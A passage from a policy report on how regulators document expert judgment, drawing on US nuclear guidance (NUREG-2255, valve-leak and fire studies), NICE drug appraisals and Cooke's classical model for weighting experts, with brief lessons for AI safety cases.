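In the NRC's experience, the biggest challenge is probably getting experts to understand a question in the same way. In the human-error study, the organisers asked how likely a condition was to lead to a given failure, but several experts estimated how often the condition occurred. The organisers explained the difference repeatedly, but one expert still answered the wrong question, and the lead integrator left that expert's judgment out. A reader who saw only the combined probability would not have known that a judgment had been left out, or why.

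Experts should receive the data at least a month before the first workshop, but only after some initial training about bias. Without that training, they may settle on a position while reading and then adjust it too little, which is known as anchoring. However, the NRC reports that merely telling experts about biases seems to have little effect.

Practice with probabilities worked better. In one study, some experts were still uncomfortable with probability distributions after a day of elicitation. The organisers gave them a calibration exercise the next morning, and the panel became much better at discussing and expressing its uncertainty. But the exercise has to resemble the real task. In the fire study, the calibration exercise was to predict events at the 2012 Summer Olympics, and several experts declined because they saw no connection with burning cables.

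The panel discusses evidence and makes judgments in separate workshops. At the first, resource experts present data and models while the others question them, and nobody proposes an estimate. At the second, each proponent presents and defends an estimate. The proponents may revise their estimates after the discussion, and the team records their reasons.

To elicit an estimate, the facilitator starts with the extremes, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The facilitator might ask for a leak rate that the true rate has only a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding. The expert then imagines that the true rate turned out to be 10% or 15% above that figure and explains how this could have happened. If the expert easily finds a plausible explanation, the upper limit was too low and the expert should raise it. The facilitator asks about the values in between only after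 this check.

The integrators combine the judgments and present the preliminary result at a third workshop, where the experts can object that it misrepresents the range of views. The choice of averaging method can change the result a great deal. Suppose five experts put a failure rate at 1 in 100 million per hour and a sixth puts it at 1 in 1 million. The ordinary average is about 17.5 in 100 million. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, is about 2.2 in 100 million, an eighth as high. Research cited by the NRC suggests that the geometric mean performs best when experts are independent and well calibrated and gets worse when they are not, but a regulator rarely knows in advance whether they are.

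The NRC has not decided whether integrators may give some experts more weight than others. NUREG-2255 lists the question as future work and warns that weighting without a proper rationale may add bias. It does give guidance on recording the integrators' choices.

### What the record must contain

The final report should explain what the team did, why and who did it. The NRC asks for at least the following:

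- the process, the reasons for choosing it and the justification for any departure from the recommended steps or principles;
- all the data that the experts considered, including data they did not use, and how they used the rest;
- the key assumptions;
- each question and the resulting judgment, with the reasoning behind it, and the team's responses to the peer reviewers;
- any calculations or models that the experts considered important;
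- how decision-makers will use the result, what may have biased it, what limits apply to its use, how long it should remain valid and what would require an update.

A list of unused data discourages experts from quietly dropping inconvenient results. In the fire study, the panel used statistical tests to decide which data to combine and to identify outliers, which it then discussed explicitly. Its peer reviewers warned future teams not to discard outliers on statistical grounds alone, because an unusual test result may show real behaviour that the models leave out. Readers can consider that possibility if they know what the panel excluded.

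The list has no separate entry for why nobody could collect the missing data, though the general duty to explain the reasons for the work arguably covers it. The decision to ask experts instead of running tests deserves its own explanation because it is easy to abuse.

The team must preserve each expert's input and explain how it treated disagreements and outliers. It must also show how dissenting views affect the combined result and its intended use. If experts differ so widely that no single figure can represent them, the report should present each significantly different view as a separate result that analysts can use on its own. In the example above, the sixth expert's estimate would remain visible whichever average the integrators chose.

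Dissent can also disappear when analysts convert judgments into a form their software accepts. The NRC quotes a warning that fitting experts' estimates to one standard curve, the beta distribution, may have hidden cases where the panel held two competing views of how the world works. A curve with one peak would put the highest probability somewhere between the two views, where perhaps none of the experts would have put it. NUREG-2255, which is itself guidance on transparency, attributes this passage to the valve-leak study, but the passage concerns equipment that starts by itself when fire damages a cable, which was the subject of the fire study.

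Recording how long a judgment should remain valid forces experts to say what would change their minds. The NRC calls a seismic study a "snapshot in time". To decide whether an old study is still good enough, analysts do a level 1 study with the latest information and compare the results. They may then keep the original, correct an error in its documentation, revise the affected part or replace the whole study.

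Keeping each expert's results allows later analysts to reuse them. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) reports experts' estimates of how often pipes of different sizes would break. The NRC later compared earlier operating experience with the record from 2005 to mid-2024 and updated the frequencies of precursor failures, which are lesser defects that could lead to a break. Its starting point for the break frequencies was the geometric mean of the original experts' results, which its analysts could calculate because they had each expert's results. The new data concern precursors, so they cannot directly confirm the experts' estimates of large breaks, but they can show whether pipes are deteriorating faster than before.

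### Named experts and conflicts of interest

NUREG-2255 requires experts to be willing to have their judgments publicly attributed. The report should document each expert's name, background and contribution to the result. The NRC reasons that users want to know where information comes from and that experts should stand behind their views. Names also allow outsiders to consider an expert's estimate alongside that person's employer, earlier publications and later statements.

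Publicity can make experts less candid, a problem the NRC hardly discusses. An expert who expects a low accident rate but privately thinks a disaster is quite possible may hesitate to put that concern in writing, especially if future clients will read it. Experts may also become reluctant to revise an estimate they have defended in front of colleagues. The NRC tries to reduce pressure within the panel by having experts take turns and by not requiring consensus. These measures help during the workshop but don't protect experts' careers afterwards.

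The NRC expects experts to disclose even an apparent conflict of interest at the start. Employees of companies that hold or seek a licence, and people who receive substantial support from those companies, should not serve unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community. The NRC also repeats earlier guidance that experts should state any conflicts in writing, and that a professional opinion so fixed that no data or argument could change it counts as a conflict.

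Much depends on how strictly an organiser reads "unique", because the people who know a component best in a specialised industry often work for its maker or user. Experience at Yucca Mountain suggests a strict reading. Kotra and colleagues note that critics faulted the Department of Energy for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors, with little or no outside peer review. An organiser who needs a company's specialist could appoint that person as a resource expert, who explains the component but does not estimate how often it fails.

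### The valve-leak study of 2015

In a pressurised-water reactor, valves separate the high-pressure reactor coolant system from other systems that use weaker pipes. If the valves leak badly, pressure can burst a weaker pipe, possibly outside the containment building. Analysts call this an interfacing system loss-of-coolant accident, or ISLOCA. A team from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory elicited estimates of four things for an NRC risk assessment of a US plant:

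- how often a single valve develops a large internal leak;
- how likely two valves in a row are to fail from a common cause;
- how likely an open valve is to fail to close against the pressure;
- where a pipe is likely to break.

According to the NRC, the panel had six specialists, who acted as both resource and proponent experts. A facilitator, a technical integrator and a project manager ran the study. To save money, the team replaced the first workshop with individual video interviews, in which the experts gave their initial judgments. The team then held one group meeting.

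The experts struggled to estimate leak rates of about 1 in 100 million per hour or lower. Most had no experience with such rare events, and the probabilities in their training exercise had been far larger. The facilitator showed them a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes, which they found helpful. But those odds are also much larger than the leak rates, so the chart may have given the experts a better sense of small numbers without making their estimates more accurate.

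At the group meeting, the team discovered that the experts and the NRC defined "common cause failure" in several different ways. Nobody had noticed during the training or the interviews because the term is so familiar in risk assessment. The difference in definition can have a dominant effect on the result. If a valve has a 1 in 100 million chance of a large leak each hour, it has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of one in a year. If two such valves fail independently, the chance that both leak in the same year is about 1 in 130 million. But if 1% of large leaks (an invented figure) have a cause that also affects the second valve, the chance is about 1 in 1.1 million, more than 100 times as high.

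The lead integrator asked the experts to adopt the NRC's definition because the NRC's model would use their answers. The request was sensible, but the experts felt pressure from the NRC's staff, who had joined the discussion when they were supposed only to observe. The NRC now suggests giving observers a fixed time to speak at the end of each day, or appointing one of the sponsor's specialists as a resource expert. Either arrangement would let the sponsor explain what its model needs without influencing the estimates.

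The worksheets also confused some experts. One column gave the size of a leak as a diameter in inches and another gave its flow in gallons per minute, and some experts were unsure which they were estimating. The flow figures also did not correctly match the sizes for the intended use, an error the project team missed when it tested the sheets. In other cases, no expert directly estimated the quantity the risk assessment needed, and a mathematical model calculated it from inputs the experts supplied. An auditor would therefore need the worksheets and the model's formula as well as the experts' answers.

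The questions covered valves, pipes and risk modelling, and few people are expert in all three. The team asked every expert to answer every question but let them skip any they felt unqualified to answer, which they rarely did. After the meeting, the experts rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5. The team reasoned that knowledge of one area may help with another and that experts are the best judges of their own competence.

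Neither the project team nor the reviewer thought this worked very well, and the study's report named it as a possible source of bias. Self-ratings measure confidence, and the people who know least about a subject may not realise how much they are missing. If the integrators used the ratings as weights, a modest valve specialist's estimate could count for less than a confident risk modeller's. If they ignored the ratings, a pipe expert's guess about valves would count as much as a valve expert's estimate. The NRC advises teams to find experts who are comfortable in all the areas, or to narrow the problem. Another option, untested in these studies, is to let experts answer only the questions they were chosen to answer.

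The study had no formal peer reviewer. An NRC staff member who took part throughout filled the role and later helped to write NUREG-2255. That person knew the study well and reports its faults frankly, but worked for the organisation that had commissioned it. An outside reviewer would have found it easier to object when NRC staff joined the discussion.

### Review after the elicitation

The industry's PRA standard adds only broad requirements on the use of expert judgment. The NRC developed NUREG-2255 to be compatible with the standard and to give more practical detail. Technical staff at the sponsoring organisation review the final report on the experts' judgments, and may challenge the process or ask for more documentation before anyone uses the numbers. A PRA that uses the results may also go out for comment. In 2022, the NRC sought comments on a draft by Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues,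 *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, which was part of the project that the valve-leak study served.

For seismic studies, the NRC does not consider the peer review complete until the reviewers also write a closure letter. They must confirm that the team evaluated the evidence objectively, captured the range of defensible interpretations and documented its reasons. The documentation must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the hazard calculation. An analyst who cannot reproduce a figure from the report has therefore found a specific gap in it.

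None of these checks determines how much weight a regulator should give to experts' judgments when other evidence conflicts with them. The NRC explicitly excludes that question from NUREG-2255.

NUREG-2255 is guidance and is not binding by itself. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance documents by late November 2026, so anyone who wants to copy the NRC's approach should check which version is in force. The case for keeping a full record does not depend on American law.

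### Is the effort worthwhile?

A full elicitation may involve a dozen or more people and three workshops of up to three days each. Some past teams underestimated the work of combining the judgments and used up their time or money over several meetings without reaching a final result. Defenders of the method reply that teams can reduce the effort for smaller questions. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop that applied the guidance. Six experts discussed how to estimate the time plant operators need to respond to an event, and two more contributed by email. The experts received only about seven pages of material.

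This is only a partial answer. The workshop collected practical knowledge but did not ask for any probabilities, which would have been the hardest part of the work. It also had no participatory peer review because the budget was too small. A regulator should be wary of such savings, because a project team under pressure can do without the reviewer more easily than any other participant.

Sharing studies and making them last longer are better ways to reduce the cost. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) was written partly to keep studies useful for longer by letting analysts test new data against the existing model and its assumptions. Operators of several plants can also share one regional earthquake study and add details about their own sites. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC asked the operators of all US commercial reactors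 to reassess their seismic hazards, and they did so through level 3 studies. An industry whose plants cost billions of dollars can afford these studies.

A more serious criticism is that a careful process may still produce a wrong number. The NRC says that good judgments should be well calibrated, but concedes that nobody can demonstrate this when the truth is unknown, so it relies on the quality of the process instead. But bias training has a limited effect, and the NRC cites research suggesting that some biases are even stronger in groups than in individuals.

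The fire study shows how an elicitation can follow the rules and still neglect the most uncertain questions. Its panel spent a lot of time on cases with plenty of test data and less on those with little, where it most needed expert judgment. It also spent most of its time on how often damaged cables would start equipment by mistake, and much less on how long the equipment would run. It settled on one distribution of that duration for alternating-current circuits and another for direct-current circuits. The peer reviewers thought the stated uncertainty for part of the duration estimate was probably too small. The Lewis committee had found the same fault in the Reactor Safety Study more than 30 years earlier.

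The fire study's own peer reviewers identified the problem in writing, so anyone using the duration estimates knows to allow for a wider range. Their comments could not supply the missing discussion, however. Agreement between two such studies would not prove either of them right. If procedure caused the differences between the seismic studies of the 1980s, a common procedure should bring later results closer together, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

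## How does health technology appraisal document expert judgment?

NICE recommends about 70 medicines a year to England's National Health Service (NHS), so it can't organise three workshops for every uncertain number. Instead, the company selling the medicine builds the economic model and collects the experts' judgments, and an independent team looks for faults. Like the company, an AI developer that writes its own safety case has better information than anyone else and a financial interest in the result.

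### What an appraisal decides

NICE measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long patients live with how well they live. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and so do two years at half that quality. To judge value for money, NICE calculates the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

ICER = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

On 1 April 2026, the cost per QALY gained that NICE normally considers acceptable rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. There is no exact cut-off. If a committee rejects a treatment that costs less than £25,000 per QALY, it must explain what it doubts about the model's inputs or the certainty of the result. Above £25,000, it must explicitly consider how certain the estimate is.

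In an invented example, a new therapy costs £200,000 more per patient than the current one, and each patient it saves from an early death gains 20 QALYs. If it saves 40 patients in 100, the average gain is 8 QALYs and the ICER is £25,000 per QALY. If it saves only 25, the average gain is 5 QALYs and the ICER is £40,000 per QALY. A three-year trial may not show which survival rate is right, and whether the NHS buys the therapy could depend on the answer.

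### How outsiders test the company's model

A company normally has 56 days from NICE's invitation to submit its evidence. If it submits a model, outsiders must be able to run it in standard software such as Excel or R, and the company must give NICE full access to the code. An external assessment group, usually a university team, then examines the submission. Within 21 days, NICE sends the company questions and requests for further analysis, and the company has 14 days to respond. The assessment group can change the company's assumptions, rerun the model and report the effect on the result.

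A committee then questions the group, the company and experts, usually in public. Those questioned leave before the committee agrees its recommendation. Committees normally decide by consensus, and the minutes record any vote.

The assessment groups have considerable influence. According to the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the ICER that committees used was closer to the group's figure than to the company's in 70% of topics in 2024–25, up from 55% the year before. Companies therefore can't expect a committee to accept their calculations, though these percentages don't prove that the groups were right.

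NICE publishes the committee's papers with confidential passages blacked out, but the committee and the assessment group see everything. Companies must list each confidential item and the reason for withholding it. If a document arrives without this list, NICE treats nothing in it as confidential. If someone challenges the secrecy, the company must defend it publicly and supply evidence, but the company keeps the final say over release. Patient groups and other registered stakeholders can get a working copy of the model if they sign a confidentiality agreement. They may run it only to test its reliability and must delete it once NICE publishes its final guidance.

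NICE often has to black out the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, because readers could use it to work out a secret discount. Even then, NICE says the gain in quality-adjusted life years should stay visible, so the public can see how much benefit the company expects without learning the price. An AI regulator could similarly withhold the details of a successful attack on a safeguard but publish the probability that the developer inferred from it.

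### Survival after the trial ends

Expert judgment can enter any part of an economic model. Van Hest and co-authors reviewed 25 company submissions from 2018 and 2019 and found that 23 used experts in some form, to inform a total of 173 inputs. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) report in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that only four of the appraisals gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

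The most important judgment is often about long-term survival, because survival curves that are almost identical during the trial can diverge widely when analysts extend them. Analysts cannot tell from a good fit to the first three years which curve will be right in year 20.

To choose between them, analysts have to consider the hazard, which is the risk of dying at a given moment for someone still alive. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, a technical guide funded by NICE, suggest testing experts' estimates against a simple scenario in which the hazard stays constant after a chosen time t. The share of patients alive at a later time T is then

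S(T) = S(t) × exp(−h × (T − t))

where S(t) is the share alive at time t and h is the hazard per year.

Suppose half the patients are alive after three years and the hazard is then 0.10 a year. If it stays there, about 25% will be alive at ten years. An expert who says 40% must believe the hazard will fall to an average of about 0.03. That may be reasonable if the treatment cures some patients, but the expert should be able to explain it. If the same expert has just said the risk will not fall, the two answers conflict. Oakley and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the trial's own estimates, so a facilitator can compare the answer with a range rather than a single figure.

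They recommend that experts give their estimates before seeing the company's extended curves, to avoid anchoring. They also caution that a clinician may have seen hundreds of patients on the existing treatment but followed few or none for many years on the new one, and may be able to distinguish only large differences, such as 10% survival from 1%. If several curves fit both the data and the experts' judgments, the company should report the cost-effectiveness result for each.

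### What NICE asks companies to report

NICE accepts expert elicitation when trials, other studies and patient registries provide no evidence, or when the committee considers it appropriate. It prefers structured methods, which typically involve training the experts about bias and then asking them for probability distributions. It warns that all elicited evidence carries a risk of bias and high uncertainty, even when the method is structured.

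NICE treats expert opinion separately from elicitation. Clinicians and patients may comment on any relevant matter, in words or numbers, to support or challenge observed data. If they provide numbers, the company must report its methods as clearly as it would for an elicitation, including how it chose the experts and combined their answers.

But this requirement covers only opinions stated as numbers. A company can show clinicians a curve, ask whether it looks plausible and report that they agreed. The company has then used their judgment to choose a curve that may decide the appraisal, though no clinician stated a probability. The "expert consensus" label in Google DeepMind's scheming argument has a similar weakness. A regulator should apply its reporting rules to any expert judgment that supports a choice in the model, even if it isn't stated as a number.

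Oakley and colleagues ask for more than NICE's manual does. They want companies to publish each expert's estimates as well as the combined result, the evidence the experts received, and enough detail for someone else to repeat the exercise. They would name the experts and disclose their conflicts of interest, but not reveal who gave which estimate. US nuclear guidance requires public attribution. A compromise would be to publish the estimates anonymously and tell the regulator who gave each one.

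### The Medical Research Council protocol and its rivals

NICE's manual gives the British Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol as an example for companies to follow. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) developed it with the council's funding and describe it in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*. They choose experts for their knowledge of the subject and ask them about things that can be observed, such as the number of patients alive after four years, because few clinicians could directly estimate the parameters of a survival curve.

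Each expert answers alone. In the preferred method, the organisers divide the possible answers into intervals and the expert spreads a set of chips across them. If there are 20 chips, each represents a 5% probability, so an expert who puts six chips on "30 to 40 patients" gives that interval a 30% chance. Analysts turn each expert's chips into a probability distribution and then combine the distributions in a linear pool:

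f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)] ÷ n

Here fᵢ(x) is expert i's distribution and n is the number of experts. Each expert has equal weight unless the organisers can justify different weights. If three experts give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 90% that more than half the patients will survive, the pooled probability is 40%.

Soares and colleagues wrote their report for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. They compare the MRC protocol with four others:

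| Protocol | Do experts discuss their estimates? | How does the group reach a result? | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRC | Optional | Equal-weight average of individual distributions | Face-to-face sessions are hard to arrange for scattered specialists |
| Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) | Yes, after individual estimates | Experts agree what a rational, impartial observer would believe | Consensus can make the range too narrow |
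| Modified Delphi | No, but they see anonymous summaries between rounds | Average after a fixed number of rounds | Repeated rounds take time |
| Cooke's classical method | Not required | Weighted average that favours experts who did well on test questions | Good test questions may be hard to find |
| IDEA | Yes, between two rounds of individual estimates | Average of the second estimates | No guidance on fitting distributions |

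Some ways of averaging experts' estimates can hide their disagreement. In the version of IDEA that Oakley and colleagues describe, analysts average the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. If one expert expects survival of 5–15% and another expects 45–55%, the averaged range is 25–35%, which neither of them believes. A linear pool would keep both ranges, with a gap between them. SaferAI's cyber model also uses IDEA to collect estimates, but it avoids this problem by drawing each simulated result from a single expert's distributions.

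Researchers have little basis for declaring one protocol the best. *Experiences of structured elicitation for model based cost-effectiveness analyses* describes existing research on elicitation methods as "inconsistent and non-committal", and suggests that this may be a main reason why few analysts use formal elicitation. The ISPOR task force also makes no specific recommendations on practice. Its comparison of protocols is not always clear, since it credits IDEA with recording experts' reasons and then lists the absence of recorded reasons among IDEA's weaknesses.

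The task force's broad advice is that the MRC protocol may suit urgent decisions, and that discussion and consensus may help when little evidence exists. Consensus is less suitable for deciding what to research next, because it can conceal disagreements that research might resolve. Frontier AI developers have little evidence and also need to decide what to study, so it would make sense for them to let experts discuss the evidence but to collect and publish each expert's estimates from before and after the discussion.

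STEER, a free set of templates and training materials that closely follows the MRC protocol, helps organisers from design to reporting. Its tools run in Excel and the statistical language R. A company used STEER materials in a 2024 appraisal of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, for people with Hodgkin lymphoma. As Oakley and colleagues describe, the company checked whether the experts had worked for it before and gave them evidence from a systematic literature review. The experts answered a training question and then estimated how many of 100 patients on standard care would still be alive after four years. They entered their estimates by placing chips in an Excel sheet and typed their reasons in a box, and the company included the reasons in an appendix.

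The experts then met to discuss the combined distribution. The discussion helped explain why their estimates differed, but the experts could not revise them. An expert who realised during the meeting that they had misread the question could not have corrected the mistake. The main submission also does not make clear whether the company gave every expert equal weight. The organisers could easily have added a second round of estimates, and the submission could have explained the weights in one sentence.

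### A leukaemia therapy appraised twice

Tisagenlecleucel treats a type of leukaemia in children and young adults using the patient's own immune cells, which are altered to attack the cancer. Its first appraisal, NICE's *Tisagenlecleucel for treating relapsed or refractory B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia*, ended in 2018 without a recommendation for routine use because the most plausible cost-effectiveness estimates were too high and NICE was uncertain how long patients would live.

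According to slides that NICE prepared for its committee, the survival curve from pooled trial results flattened after about 32 months, which suggested that many of the remaining patients were cured. But few patients may still be under observation at the end of a survival curve, so it can look flat because nobody in a small group happened to die. A cure could give these children decades more life, but a model that assumed a cure would greatly exaggerate the benefit if they later relapsed.

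NICE was able to leave the question open in 2018 by letting the NHS pay for the therapy through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which gives patients access to promising drugs while researchers collect more evidence. Researchers collected data on survival, later stem cell transplants and the use of immunoglobulin, a supportive treatment, until June 2023. The committee met again in March 2024.

For the second appraisal, the manufacturer, Novartis, also used structured elicitation. It recruited three UK clinicians who knew both the new and existing treatments, asked them to declare conflicts of interest, and sent them the latest trial results and a summary of current treatment. The clinicians separately estimated what percentage of patients on each treatment would be alive at several later times. They then met to discuss their estimates and judge how well different survival curves matched them. Oakley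 and colleagues infer that the clinicians saw the extended curves only after giving their estimates, which would have followed good practice.

The main submission leaves out much of what a reviewer would need, including how the clinicians expressed their uncertainty, how Novartis combined their answers and what it did when their plausible ranges differed. It also leaves unclear how the discussion affected the choice of curve. These gaps matter more with only three experts, because each has a third of the weight in a simple average. An assessment group at the University of Sheffield reviewed the submission, but NICE published the papers with confidential material blacked out.

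The committee concluded that the therapy would be an important addition to treatment, and NICE recommended it for routine use in May 2024. By then NICE had several more years of evidence, including data from NHS patients, which was more informative than any elicitation in 2018 could have been. NICE now requires a company that proposes such an arrangement to state the main uncertainties, what data could resolve them, how long the study will last and how it will analyse the results. An AI developer could do the same for a limited release. But a developer may be unable to undo the harm if its first estimate was too optimistic, whereas the NHS can stop buying a medicine that works less well than expected.

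### When a committee rejects the experts' numbers

In *Use and Acceptability of Structured Expert Elicitation in NICE Technology Appraisals*, Rupniewska, Mehboob and colleagues found 29 NICE evaluations that used structured elicitation. The published guidance discussed the elicitation in only eight of them, and in six of those the committee accepted all or some of the elicited values. Those six cases are encouraging for companies that use elicitation, but they don't show how committees treated the evidence in the 21 evaluations where the guidance didn't discuss it.

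In appraisal TA891, the committee rejected the elicited values. It was concerned about the uncertainty in the method and the results, and about how the company had used the values in its model, which applied them to the effectiveness of only one of the treatments being compared.

Using expert estimates for only one of two treatments can create a false difference in benefit. Suppose experts tend to overestimate survival by five percentage points. If they estimate survival only for the new treatment, and the company takes the other figure from a trial, the calculated benefit will be five points too high. The errors would cancel if the experts estimated both figures. The same problem could affect an estimate of uplift, the extra risk from an AI model, if experts judge how likely attackers are to succeed with the model and the developer uses historical records to estimate how likely they are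 to succeed without it.

In TA1115, the company said that structured elicitation supported its survival curve. The committee preferred the assessment group's curves and did not discuss the elicitation further. A reader can't tell whether the committee found a fault in the elicitation, thought the experts were wrong or had better evidence. Regulators, like developers, should explain their judgments in writing. A regulator that sets aside experts' estimates should record why, so that the next company knows what to improve.

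### How often companies use formal elicitation

Oakley and colleagues reviewed 35 cancer appraisals, most of them published in 2023 and 2024. Only four used structured elicitation for long-term survival. According to the review's table, companies consulted experts less formally in 26, and in five nobody outside the company checked the extended survival curves (the text gives slightly different totals). Companies often summarised a consultation in a single sentence saying that experts had found the chosen curve valid.

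Even the structured exercises could be hard to follow. In an appraisal of daratumumab, a drug for multiple myeloma, the company involved ten clinicians, but two gave only initial feedback, five commented on the survival curves after the meeting and one gave no feedback. A reader who saw only the total could therefore overestimate how many had judged the curves. The clinicians also ranked the company's preferred curves, but the main submission doesn't make clear whether they did this before or after giving their own estimates.

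Oakley and colleagues could read only the companies' main submissions, so some of the missing details may be in unpublished appendices. Committees and assessment groups may know more than this review suggests, but outside researchers still cannot check the work.

Their guide came out in March 2025 and has so far had little visible effect. In *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals*, Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues examined 47 appraisals from the following 14 months, all with long-term survival as a key issue. Four used structured elicitation, and only one referred to the guide. In two other appraisals, the committee called the lack of structured elicitation a weakness. Some of the companies may have planned their submissions before the guide appeared, so uptake could be higher in later appraisals.

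Appraisals still document expert judgment poorly. In *Addressing Evidence Gaps Through Structured Expert Elicitation*, Gupta, Pedder and colleagues reviewed 77 appraisals published between June 2025 and June 2026. Six used structured elicitation, and four of those did not report which method. Rupniewska and colleagues could not find the number of experts in 10 of their 29 cases. Health economics consultancies produced these recent reviews and could gain work if elicitation became more common, but their findings agree with those of the academics who wrote the guide.

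### Time, cost and other objections

A company preparing a submission has good reasons to prefer a quick advisory meeting to structured elicitation, which requires a protocol, an evidence summary, training and a facilitator. Specialists may also be hard to bring together. The ISPOR task force agrees that some decisions are not important enough to justify the effort, and that experts may know too little about a new subject to give a useful range.

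The experts' part need not take long, however. Oakley and colleagues allow about two hours for introduction and training, 15 minutes for experts to estimate each quantity individually, and an hour to discuss the first quantity. Later discussions may be shorter. A workshop on two quantities should therefore take at most four and a half hours, and the organisers can split it into two sessions. Oakley and colleagues suggest another week or two to finish the report. Companies already have to review the clinical literature for their submissions, so most of the evidence summary should need little extra work. Recruiting experts is harder to speed up, so companies should begin well before the deadline.

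Oakley and colleagues suspect, though they offer no direct evidence, that companies' choice of method depends more on whether they know about structured elicitation than on whether they can afford it. Companies may also prefer not to show the committee how uncertain their experts are. A probability distribution would show this, while a sentence saying that clinicians found the curve plausible does not.

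Rare diseases are a more serious difficulty. Greaves, Goldbacher and colleagues, in *Are We SEEing It Yet?*, found one company that called structured elicitation infeasible because too few people knew the disease. In five other submissions without elicitation, the assessment groups recommended it because the missing evidence could significantly affect the treatment's estimated value. Oakley and colleagues advise using at least three experts but admit that any minimum is hard to justify. Even if only two people in the country understand a disease, their separate estimates and reasons are more useful than an unexplained assumption.

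NICE may accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for treatments mainly for children, and for innovative and complex technologies. But it tells committees to be cautious about doing so if the company has not produced the best evidence the committee could reasonably expect. AI regulators could apply the same rule. Developers should not benefit from uncertainty they could have reduced, though they should not have to provide evidence that nobody can obtain.

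The ABPI also complains that committees count uncertainty twice. A committee may choose cautious values for uncertain inputs, which raises the ICER, and then require the ICER to fall at the lower end of the acceptable range because the evidence is uncertain. In the earlier example, a committee that doubted the estimated gain of 8 QALYs might reduce it to 6, which raises the ICER from £25,000 to about £33,000, and then, because of the same doubt, set the limit at £25,000 and reject the therapy.

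A committee may still have good reasons to use both a cautious value and a stricter limit. The cautious value might allow for doubt about survival, while the stricter limit allows for doubt about the model's structure or the consequences of a wrong decision. But unless the committee records which doubt it addressed at each step, nobody can tell whether it counted the same doubt twice. An AI regulator that uses cautious estimates of attackers' success and also sets a stricter risk limit would need to keep the same kind of record.

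## How can a regulator tell whether the probabilities are any good?

A regulator with a complete record of an elicitation knows who gave each probability and why, but not whether those people's probabilities tend to be right. It can't wait for the outcomes to find out, since the safety case exists to prevent them. But it can ask the same experts other questions, whose answers it already has or will soon get, and score their replies.

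### Cooke's classical model

Good probabilities need to be informative as well as calibrated, which means that they narrow down the possible answers. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method in the 1980s, now called the classical model, that scores experts on both qualities. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works. Analysts ask each expert the questions that matter for the decision, plus roughly ten test questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert usually gives a median and a range that they believe has a 90% chance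 of containing the true value.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose we count only how many true values fall outside the expert's ranges. On ten questions, a calibrated expert misses one on average. The chance of missing three or more is about 7%, of four or more about 1.3%, and of seven or more about 1 in 110,000. An expert who misses seven almost certainly gives ranges that are too narrow. The full score also depends on whether the true values fall evenly above and below the expert's medians.

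The information score rises as the expert concentrates probability on a smaller part of the plausible range. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges. An expert's weight is then proportional to

calibration score × information score

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands and information scores by much less, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by sounding precise. The weights can be very unequal. In at least 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, one expert received all the weight.

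### Does weighting the experts help?

A regulator should not take an expert's credentials as evidence of calibration. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected the answers of 530 experts to 580 test questions in 49 studies. All the experts had been good enough to be invited onto a professional panel, but about three-quarters did badly enough that a calibrated person would have had less than a 5% chance of doing as badly.

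Weighted panels did better than equally weighted ones in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but that comparison favors the weighted panels because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. Colson and Cooke then set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the panels on the rest. The weighted panels did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would occur about one time in 1,000 if weighting made no difference. Cooke and colleagues found that they did better in 42 of the 49 studies. On the new questions, the weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but they scored higher overall because they were much more informative.

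Other researchers had been less sure. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Both analyses removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the panel on the missing question. Colson and Cooke object that this is biased against weighting, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when the panel is scored on it. They are right about the bias, but Cooke invented the weighting method and co-wrote both of the favourable reviews, so an independent analysis would be valuable.

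Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average calibration would beat 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at assessing probabilities, although the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

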